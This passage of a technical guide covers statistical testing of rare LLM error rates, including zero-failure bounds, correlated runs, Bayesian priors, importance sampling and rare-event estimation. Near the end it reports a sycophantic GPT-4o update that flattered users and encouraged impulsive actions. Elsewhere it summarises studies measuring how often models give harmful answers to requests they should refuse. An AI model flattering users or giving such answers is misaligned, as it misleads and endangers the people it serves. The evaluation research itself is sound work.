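Another problem is that a team checking the estimate after every trace may stop when the estimate happens to be low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. In this method, an imaginary gambler gains a little money on each trace without a new kind of failure and loses more on each trace with one. If the chance of a new kind of failure is still above the team's limit, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence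 that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below the limit.

Li and colleagues tested the method on coding-agent sessions whose failures fell into 538 classes. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A model grader cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

### Why finding nothing new says little about one in 100,000

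If a team reads traces until no new error classes appear, every class it found may have appeared more than once, and the Good-Turing estimate is then zero. With 1,000 traces, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.1%, which is 100 times the retailer's target.

Suppose 50 undiscovered error classes each affect one request in 500,000. Together they cause 100 errors a month, ten times the retailer's allowance. Yet a random sample of 1,000 traces has a 90% chance of containing none of these errors.

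The team can get some warning by counting kinds of request instead of errors. If 30 of the 1,000 traces are the only examples of their kind, about 3% of traffic consists of kinds of request that nobody has read. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this idea to inputs that have appeared too rarely to support a claim about reliability. Two gift-card traces, for example, are little better than none. The team can use these counts to decide where to collect more cases, but even if it covered every kind of request, the model might still fail on an unusual wording.

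The betting method requires much more evidence when the limit is one in 100,000, because each trace without a new failure can then increase the gambler's money by at most 0.001%. Multiplying the money by 20 would take at least 300,000 traces, even if none of them revealed a new failure.

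## How many error-free runs support a rate below one in 100,000

A direct test of the refund prompt's error rate also takes about 300,000 runs. Suppose the retailer draws that many new requests at random from its traffic, runs the finished prompt once on each and finds no errors. The true error rate is probably still above zero, because a prompt that rarely fails can pass a long test by luck, but this is less likely the higher the error rate is.

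### The rule of three

A prompt that fails with probability p passes one run with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in 100,000, it has a 14% chance of getting through 200,000 runs without an error and a 5% chance of getting through 300,000. The 95% upper confidence bound after n error-free runs is the error rate that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

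(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher rate would make an error-free test even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the zero-failure bound in 1983. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. After 50 error-free runs, the size of many first eval sets, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines.

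| Error rate to rule out | Error-free runs for 95% confidence | Error-free runs for 99% confidence | Cost at 95%, one-cent calls | Cost at 95%, one-dollar agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | $3 | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $30 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | $300 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | $30,000 | $3 million |

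At one cent a call, the test costs the retailer as much as nine days of ordinary traffic, so the retailer could afford to run it for every major version of the prompt. A team whose agent costs a dollar a run probably couldn't afford to test that often.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower limits. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. The upper limit after n error-free runs is then about 3.7/n, so a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 369,000 runs. A retailer that only wants to show that its error rate is low needs only the one-sided version.

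Making separate claims about several kinds of error takes more runs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that several 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all of them hold. If the retailer wanted 95% confidence that ten kinds of error each have a rate below one in 100,000, it could use 99.5% confidence for each kind, which takes about 530,000 error-free runs.

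### When an error appears

A test with one error can still support the claim, but it needs more runs. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the zero-failure bound by finding the error rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide whether to accept control software that the buyer can't inspect. For a bound of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the retailer needs about 300,000 runs with no errors, 474,000 with one or 630,000 with two.

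A prompt that meets the target can easily fail a test that requires 300,000 error-free runs. If its true error rate is five in a million, half the permitted rate, it passes only 22% of the time. At one in a million, it passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 5.8 million, or 1/58 of the permitted rate.

The retailer can give a good prompt a better chance of passing by planning a longer test that allows some errors. If the test has 1.7 million runs and allows up to ten errors, a pass still supports a 95% upper bound of one in 100,000, and a prompt with a true error rate of five in a million passes 77% of the time. At one cent a call, this test costs $17,000 instead of $3,000.

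Rejecting a bad prompt is much cheaper. If the plan allows no errors, the team can stop testing at the first one. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 requests will produce its first error after 10,000 runs on average, which cost about $100.

### Bounding a rate and estimating it

An error-free test can show that a rate is probably below a limit, but not how far below. Small tests are especially poor at distinguishing between low rates. In an example from Kaur, 520 runs without a harmful answer are 77% as likely if the harm rate is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 2,000, so the result barely distinguishes the two rates.

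Estimating the rate precisely takes far more runs. When an error rate p is measured over n runs, its standard error is roughly √(p/n), so the required number of runs is p divided by the square of the standard error. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 errors, and the 95% interval would be roughly eight to twelve errors per million requests. At one cent per call, the runs would cost $100,000. The retailer doesn't need that precision to decide whether to release the prompt, but it might if it had to choose between two prompts that both met the target.

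### Independent runs

All these figures assume that each run is an independent draw from real use and that the grader catches every error. The retailer could save work by collecting 3,000 requests and running each one 100 times, but those 300,000 runs would be much weaker evidence than one run on each of 300,000 separate requests.

If one request in 10,000 is vulnerable and the model fails on a vulnerable request 10% of the time, the overall error rate is one in 100,000. Running a vulnerable request 100 times will almost certainly reveal the problem, but a sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of including no vulnerable requests. The prompt would therefore pass the test about 74% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

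Statisticians describe this with the within-input correlation, written ρ, which measures how similar repeated runs of one input are compared with runs of different inputs. It is 0 if repetition makes no difference and 1 if each input always passes or always fails. In the example it is about 0.1. With m runs of each input, the effective number of independent runs is:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

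For the retailer, this gives 300,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 27,500. By the rule of three, that many error-free runs support an upper limit on the error rate of about one in 9,000, which would allow 109 errors a month instead of ten.

Repeating each input more times hardly helps, because the effective number of runs per input cannot exceed 1/ρ. If the retailer ran each request 1,000 times, it would pay ten times as much but raise the total effective number of runs only from 27,500 to 29,700. Running 300,000 different requests once each avoids this limit.

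The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, measured 0.258 with about 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item gave less information than two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the retailer's 3,000 repeated requests would support a limit of only about one in 2,000.

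The team can't estimate the correlation between outcomes from an error-free test, because every outcome is the same. It would have to use failures of earlier prompts, which may have failed in different ways.

Different requests can also be related. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the example of invoices that share one supplier's template. Zhao adds requests that share a service incident or the same retrieved documents. Errors may then come in bursts. Salako and Zhao (2022) model this possibility in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* by letting one failure make the next more likely.

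Suppose the retailer's error rate is one in 100,000, but after each error there is a 90% chance that the next run fails too, perhaps because an order database is briefly out of date. Errors then come in bursts of ten on average. A test of 300,000 runs contains three errors on average but only 0.3 bursts, so it has a 74% chance of being error-free. Spreading the runs over several weeks would make the result less likely to depend on a single afternoon without errors.

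*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that assuming test runs are independent sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. A system with no failures can even warrant less confidence than one with a few. A plausible reason is that a long error-free test may mean only that the runs were all alike, while scattered failures show that the runs differed.

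Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the whole approach because a program's chance of success often changes over time. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours, and then fail on 29 February 2020. If the retailer's system tells the model today's date, running the whole test in one afternoon could be a similar mistake. The test should vary that date across the year and include leap days.

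Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant failure probability may be reasonable for simple software that keeps no memory between uses. A refund prompt that starts a new session for each request is fairly close to this. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* makes the same restriction, excluding agents that carry memory between tasks. For those agents, the independent unit is probably a whole session between resets, so the retailer would have to count sessions rather than requests.

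### Why a fix restarts the count

If the model makes an error on run 180,000 and the team adds a sentence to the prompt in response, the earlier successes are evidence about the old prompt. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, say that testing then has to start from scratch, because nobody can be sure that a fix has worked. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

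Even if a team perfectly fixes every error a test finds, it can't count that test's runs as error-free. Suppose a prompt has 20 error classes, each affecting one request in a million, so its error rate is two in 100,000. A test of 300,000 runs will reveal about five of them. If the team fixes those five without causing any new problems, it will know of no remaining errors, but the other 15 classes will still cause 1.5 errors per 100,000 requests.

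If a team restarts the test often, a prompt is more likely to pass by chance. A prompt with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing each test. If ten successive versions all have this error rate, there's a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore report how many versions it tested, and might require 99% confidence if it expects several attempts.

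Daniels and Tudor allow a team to keep its earlier results after a change if it can justify why the change doesn't invalidate them. If the retailer changes only the code that reads the model's decision, for example, it can run the new code on the 300,000 stored outputs. Editing the main text of a skill doesn't affect runs in which the model never opened it, as long as the skill's name and description stay the same. The team can identify those runs from the traces and repeat only the others.

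Keeping earlier results is harder to justify after a change to the prompt itself, because the model reads the prompt on every run. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that carry over evidence from before a change if the assessor can state how confident they are that the change was an improvement. For a prompt edit, the retailer would need to support that confidence with evidence such as a large paired comparison of the old and new prompts on random requests, because passing the case that previously failed is not enough.

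### Deciding when to stop

The team has to choose the number of runs and the number of permitted errors before it starts. Otherwise it may plan 300,000 runs, see one error and extend the test to 474,000, then see another and extend it to 630,000. Each stopping point would give 95% confidence if it were the only one. But with all three available, a prompt with a true error rate of one in 100,000 has a 9.4% chance of passing at one of them, nearly twice the intended 5%.

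Some sequential tests control this risk while letting a team stop early. *Physical AI* cites one that compares robot controllers with up to 32% fewer trials. The betting method that Li, Hays and colleagues used for new kinds of failure also stays valid no matter how often a team checks the results.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000 takes at least about 300,000 error-free runs under any stopping rule. A rule that accepted a prompt after 200,000 error-free runs would accept one with an error rate of one in 100,000 at least 13.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

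### What to expect from the next 300,000 requests

A 95% confidence bound means that a prompt with an error rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the prompt has a 95% probability of meeting the target. Bertolino and Strigini illustrate the difference with 10,000 programs, of which 200 have no faults. If each of the other 9,800 has a 5% chance of passing, about 490 of them pass along with the 200 fault-free ones. A program that passes therefore has a 29% chance of being fault-free.

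That example depends on how often the faulty prompts fail. Almost no prompt that fails once in 10,000 requests would complete 300,000 runs without an error. The faulty prompts most likely to pass are those with error rates just above one in 100,000, which would also do the retailer the least harm.

Calculating the probability that a particular prompt meets its target requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates before the test. The test results then update these probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini first considered a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ error-free runs, the updated probability density for a failure rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A prompt with that rate gets through another t runs with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all possible rates gives:

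probability of t more error-free runs = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. After 300,000 error-free test runs, the retailer therefore has a 50% chance of handling the next 300,000 requests without an error. Its chance of handling a month's million requests without an error is 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19 million error-free runs.

With the same prior, there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below one in 100,000, which matches the confidence level from the rule of three. The two results are compatible because a prompt can meet the target and still make errors. For example, a prompt with an error rate of one in 200,000 would average 1.5 errors in the next 300,000 requests.

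### The dispute over priors

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their "ignorance" prior was rather unrealistic, since a team usually knows something about its system before testing it. In the simplest version of their more general formula, prior evidence counts as additional error-free runs. If the retailer could justify counting its experience with a nearly identical prompt as 150,000 error-free runs, it would need only 150,000 more for a 95% probability of meeting its target.

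A conclusion that the error rate is low can rest almost entirely on a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In their examples, the assessor had to start out believing the chance was 46% to 50%, so the test added almost nothing.

Some statisticians object to including such beliefs in the calculation. Bertolino and Strigini reply that ignoring them can be absurd. If a notoriously incompetent team and the best company in the field each wrote a program that passed the same few tests, a calculation without those beliefs would give both programs the same confidence level, though nobody would trust them equally.

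However, a development method's past successes are limited evidence that it will succeed again. If it has succeeded in all of n previous projects and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed that all five succeeded.

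Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise in which the team states only the beliefs it can defend. Salako and Zhao explain that the method gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) applies the same worst-case reasoning to the probability of future operation without failure.

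Suppose the retailer can justify only some probability that its error rate is at most one in a million. The least favourable prior then puts the remaining probability just above one in 100,000, where a prompt that misses the target is most likely to pass.

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most one in a million | Probability of meeting the target after 300,000 error-free runs | Error-free runs needed for a 95% probability |
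|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 94% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 83,000 |

The choice of prior therefore changes the number of runs needed by a factor of seven. The retailer could base its prior on error rates measured in large random samples for similar prompts, but not on a perfect score on the eval set it used to write this prompt.

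## Whether targeted sampling can replace hundreds of thousands of runs

In a random test of the refund prompt, nearly all of the 300,000 runs are on requests that the model decides correctly. If the retailer knew which requests were likely to fail, it could test them more often, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the extra testing. Researchers have reported efficiency gains of up to 156 times with such methods, but the methods estimate different quantities, and several need access to the model's internals.

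### Two kinds of failure rate

The residual error rate depends on which requests happen to arrive and which answers the model happens to write. Running one request many times measures only the randomness in the model's answers to that request.

Some methods estimate the failure rate across the requests that users send, while others estimate the probability of failure on one fixed request, F(x) in Zhao's sum. A team using the second kind has to repeat the estimate over a representative sample of requests to get the residual error rate.

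| Method | What it estimates | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over requests | Average failure rate for a known mix of requests | Ordinary model calls |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest requests | Highest failure probability in a larger set of requests | Token probabilities, or many runs of each request |
| Sampling from a related model | Failure probability on one request | Token probabilities from both models |
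| Splitting during generation | Failure probability on one request | Control over partial answers and, to save runs, the model's internal activations |
| Splitting on activations | How often random inputs produce a particular token | The model's internal activations |

Activations are the numbers that a model computes between reading its input and choosing a token. Commercial APIs don't normally expose them.

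### Importance sampling in numbers

Suppose 1% of the retailer's requests contain an ambiguous date such as 03/04/26. The prompt produces a wrong decision on one in 1,000 of these requests and none of the others, so its overall error rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 requests would include about 200 with ambiguous dates and have an 82% chance of containing no errors.

With importance sampling, the retailer could draw 10,000 requests with ambiguous dates and 10,000 without. It would then see about ten failures. Each has to count for less than a full failure, because the test includes ambiguous dates 50 times as often as customers send them. The weight of a request is its share of the traffic divided by its share of the test, which is 1% / 50% = 0.02 for an ambiguous date and 99% / 50% = 1.98 for any other request. The general formula is:

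estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, P is the probability of the request in real traffic and Q is its probability in the test. If 20,000 runs produce ten failures, each with P/Q = 0.02, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 20,000, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about three in a million. Without importance sampling, matching that would take a million runs on random requests, 50 times as many.

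The saving depends on the other 99% of requests never failing. Suppose they fail once in 100,000, so the true overall rate is about two in 100,000. The 10,000 runs without ambiguous dates have a 90% chance of containing no failure, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. If one failure does appear, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the true rate, as long as every request that can fail has some chance of being in the test, but a single test will probably be wrong.

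By the rule of three, 10,000 error-free runs on ordinary requests only put an upper bound of about three in 10,000 on their error rate. To show that those requests fail less than once in 100,000, the retailer still needs about 300,000 error-free runs.

### Learning which requests to test

In that example, the retailer already suspected that ambiguous dates caused failures. Kim and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy method to learn from failures which requests to sample more often. They applied it to their mathematics templates, where many failures shared a single value.

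1. Fill each slot in the template at random, with every value equally likely, and run the resulting questions.
2. Keep the questions that the model got wrong.
3. For each slot, calculate the share of failures that contain each value. Weight each failure by P/Q, so that values the test already favours don't count too heavily.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If there were no failures, leave them alone.
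5. Repeat for ten rounds, drawing each new set of questions from the updated probabilities.
6. Mix the final distribution with 10% to 50% of the original one. Every question can then still appear, and with a 10% mix no failure can have a weight above 10.
7. Estimate the failure rate with the importance sampling formula.

Suppose one of the retailer's 12 date formats accounts for 80% of the failures. That format starts with 8.3% of the test requests, and its share rises to about 15% after one round and about 55% after ten. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution lowers the ten-round share to about 50%.

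The method adjusts each slot separately, which can waste runs. If the model fails on ambiguous dates with gift cards and on leap days with bank cards, the test will also sample the two harmless pairings more often.

Kim and colleagues compared how many runs the method and random sampling each needed for a 99% confidence interval of the same width. The method needed from about as many runs as random sampling to 156 times fewer. The largest saving was exceptional. With a 10% mix, across the 17 combinations of model and template that had failures at the highest number of votes, the median saving was 4.6 times and the second largest was 17 times.

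Majority voting accounts for much of the saving. The 156-fold saving came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 16 votes per question. With four votes on the same template, the saving was only 1.06-fold, because occasional slips remained, and these are harder to predict. Kim and colleagues didn't test single answers, which are what the retailer's customers receive, and they expect the method to be less effective for those.

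With voting, the number of runs also understates how many answers the model must generate. Kim and colleagues counted one run per question, however many answers went into the vote, so 100,000 runs with 16 votes each represent 1.6 million generated answers. The same undercount applies to random sampling, so the ratio between the two is still fair.

The tests were also partly simulated. Kim and colleagues generated between 16 and 40 answers to each of roughly 100,000 questions per template, then sampled repeatedly from those saved answers. They reported the most efficient settings among those whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. A team testing a new prompt couldn't choose its settings this way, because it wouldn't know the true rate.

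The lowest nonzero failure rate they measured was 17 in 100,000. At one in 100,000, the method would be hard to start, because it can't favour any value until a failure occurs. A first round of 10,000 questions would have a 90% chance of producing no failures.

For combinations that produced no failures, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 5.3 in a million, which would meet the retailer's target. The figure matches the exact 99% limit for a million independent error-free runs, but these runs were not independent. A million draws from a store of 100,000 questions repeat each question about ten times, using the same saved answers. If each question counted once, the bound would be 5.3 in 100,000, which is above the target. The store holds several answers to each question, so it contains somewhat more evidence than that, but redrawing them adds no evidence. The bound also applies only to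 majority votes on one template, with every value equally likely.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses provide information about a model's risk of failure before the first failure appears. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each request in a small set would produce a given bad output. They then used the ten riskiest requests to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

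To make the prediction, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer requests.

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a wrong decision, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have an exponent of −2.67, or about a one-in-460 chance of a wrong decision, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have about a 1.7% chance.

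Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly for attempts to obtain dangerous information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They also forecast the probability of at least one failure when each request gets a single answer, which is closer to what the retailer wants to know. Starting from 1,000 requests, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so they could be badly wrong about whether the retailer would meet its target.

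Most of these tests used token probabilities, which give the chance of a specific output without generating it. The retailer could do the same if its API returned token probabilities and the model wrote "approve" or "refuse" before anything else. Otherwise, it would have to run each request many times. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request, and sometimes 500, and their worst-case forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. But 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests is already 100,000 runs, and 100 answers are too few to distinguish a failure probability of one in 1,000 from zero.

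*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why these forecasts go wrong. One cause is how the method plots the highest scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the average rarity of that score on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. This makes risk appear to rise faster with rarity than it does, so the forecast tends to be too high. Jones and colleagues' results fit this, since their worst-case forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* calls overestimating risk the favourable direction for safety.

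The forecast can also be too low if the true curve bends upwards beyond the tested requests, because the straight line then falls below it. It can be far too low if the eval set lacks a rare kind of request on which the model often fails, because the line then describes only the other requests. A kind that makes up one request in 10,000 will probably be absent from a set of 1,000, but will appear about ten times in 100,000.

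This happened with real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. They could make forecasts more accurate by retraining the model, but a team that only writes prompts can't do that.

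### Rare answers to one request

A request that passes once may still fail on a later run. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

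To measure such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from a related model that fails more often. They weighted each failed answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the related model would. Suppose the related model gives a certain wrong answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1, or 0.0001. If 50 of 500 answers from the related model are that wrong answer, the estimate for the original is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000.

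Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The direct estimates used 10,000 answers per request, so they couldn't confirm rates far below one in 10,000. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests 25 times without trying to provoke failures. For one request to Phi-4, another of the five models, the worst rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

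Reweighting can miss failures that the related model rarely writes. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied this using code with security flaws. When the related model failed in different ways from the original, one reweighted estimate was 77 times too low. Another was 11 times too high because a single rare failure had a very large weight.

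Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, extrapolates instead. It measures failures in a version of the model where they are common, then uses the token probabilities of those failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as that version is brought closer to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, in tests with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Each measurement used 1,024 graded answers and a few thousand ungraded ones. The evidence covers fixed prompts and short pieces of code from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. The method also needs full token probabilities from two versions of the model.

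A third approach edits answers instead of using a second model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly cut off a finished text partway through, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result so that unusual texts became more common. After correcting for this preference, they studied how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. A refund decision is much harder to approach in small steps, because it is either right or wrong.

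### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting methods turn one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure requires a risk score to pass five thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that pass one threshold also pass the next, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In general:

P(failure) = P(pass level 1) × P(pass level 2 | passed level 1) × … × P(pass level k | passed level k − 1)

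The team keeps the cases that cross each threshold, makes new variants of them and tests those variants against the next threshold. With 1,000 cases used to estimate each step, this would take about 5,000 cases in total. The method works only if the score measures progress towards failure and the variants are representative of all the cases that cross the threshold.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to a problem posed in 2024 by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Wu and Hilton wanted to know how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next token, in cases where the probability of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The model always chose its most probable token, so only the input was random.

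Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. One searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them, but for the rarest tokens it often found none, so the estimate was zero. The other split each input's activations into two parts and combined parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs gave a million combinations, but this method required assuming that the two parts were independent.

Parulekar and Liu instead moved the activations step by step towards the ones that would produce the token. They compared their estimates with counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. Their method was usually less biased than Wu and Hilton's second approach, which tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. But its estimates were sometimes far too low, because its model of typical activations didn't fit the extremes. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates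 heavily, the older method did better. The models had between one and four layers, so the results provide little evidence about large commercial models.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applied splitting to the answers to one fixed prompt. The method pauses a group of partly written answers, copies the ones that seem to be heading for failure and drops some of the others. It divides an answer's weight among its copies, so if an answer with a weight of 0.001 is split into ten copies, each gets 0.0001.

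On a story prompt with a failure rate of 1.2 in 100,000, the best version of targeted sampling needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. It used the model's activations to choose which answers to copy early on. Using only the failure score required more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, because the first few words rarely show how a story will end. Even the best version's estimates varied between repetitions by more than the failure rate itself.

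Splitting has an advantage if the definition of failure changes later, because all the text comes from the original model and a team can regrade the saved answers. Liu and colleagues widened their definition after sampling, and their method's estimates stayed within 15% of the new rate. Angell and colleagues' method, which had concentrated on the old kind of failure, gave an estimate 58% too low.

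### What a team with only API access can use

The retailer can use importance sampling over requests, which needs only ordinary model calls. It can also use extrapolation if the API returns token probabilities, but the errors are too large to support a claimed error rate of one in 100,000. The output-side methods that outperform direct sampling need a second model or access to the model's internals, and splitting is of little use when a refund decision is only one or two words long.

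Real requests are a better basis for importance sampling than templates. Code can search a million stored messages for ambiguous dates, gift cards and multiple items, without running the model. The retailer then knows how common each feature is and can test as many examples of each as it wants, in customers' own words.

Targeted sampling can reject a bad prompt with far fewer runs than random sampling. If ambiguous dates appear in 1% of requests and the prompt fails on 1% of those, they alone cause an error rate of one in 10,000. A test of 300 ambiguous dates has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, while a random sample would need 30,000 requests for the same chance.

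Accepting a good prompt is much harder. If the retailer uses 270,000 of its 300,000 runs on requests it suspects will fail, only 30,000 remain to represent ordinary traffic. Even if all of those pass, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failures it didn't suspect is one in 10,000.

The retailer could use far fewer runs if it were willing to assume more. Suppose it assumes that other requests fail at most a hundredth as often as those with ambiguous dates. About 6,000 error-free runs on ambiguous dates would then support an overall bound of one in 100,000, because a low error rate on those requests would imply a much lower rate on the rest. That is 294,000 fewer runs, but testing the assumption directly would take about that many.

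Failures of earlier prompts only weakly support the assumption, because the remaining failures may involve other kinds of request. The retailer can afford the full random test, so it makes more sense to run the targeted tests first and then the random one. A team that can afford only the targeted tests should state the assumption alongside its claimed error rate.

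## Whether the evidence holds after release

A sound test result applies only to the system that produced it. For a language-model service, Zhao counts the model's weights, the system prompt, the settings for choosing tokens, document retrieval, filters, caching and the routing of requests as parts of that system. A change to any of these parts, or to what users ask, can make earlier results irrelevant. Changing the grader doesn't alter the service, but it can shift the measured error rate, so a team also has to record which grader it used.

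A change in traffic could invalidate the refund retailer's evidence even if its prompt stays the same. In January, when people spend their Christmas gift cards, gift-card requests might rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, and the number of errors on them would rise tenfold too.

A dated release of the model protects the retailer from some changes. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart. But the provider's servers can still change, and faults there can also change the answers.

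### Faults that passed the checks

Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded the answers of several Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a misconfiguration that corrupted some outputs, and a compiler bug that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one fault gave some Sonnet 4 users worse answers from 5 August to 4 September.

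Anthropic's evals missed the problem. Willison quotes the company's postmortem, which explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault doesn't always make a test case fail. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evals, but InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because a unit test can compare one component's output with a known answer, whereas an eval reveals the fault only if it changes the final result.

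OpenAI had some warning before it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evals generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release eval for sycophancy, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers.

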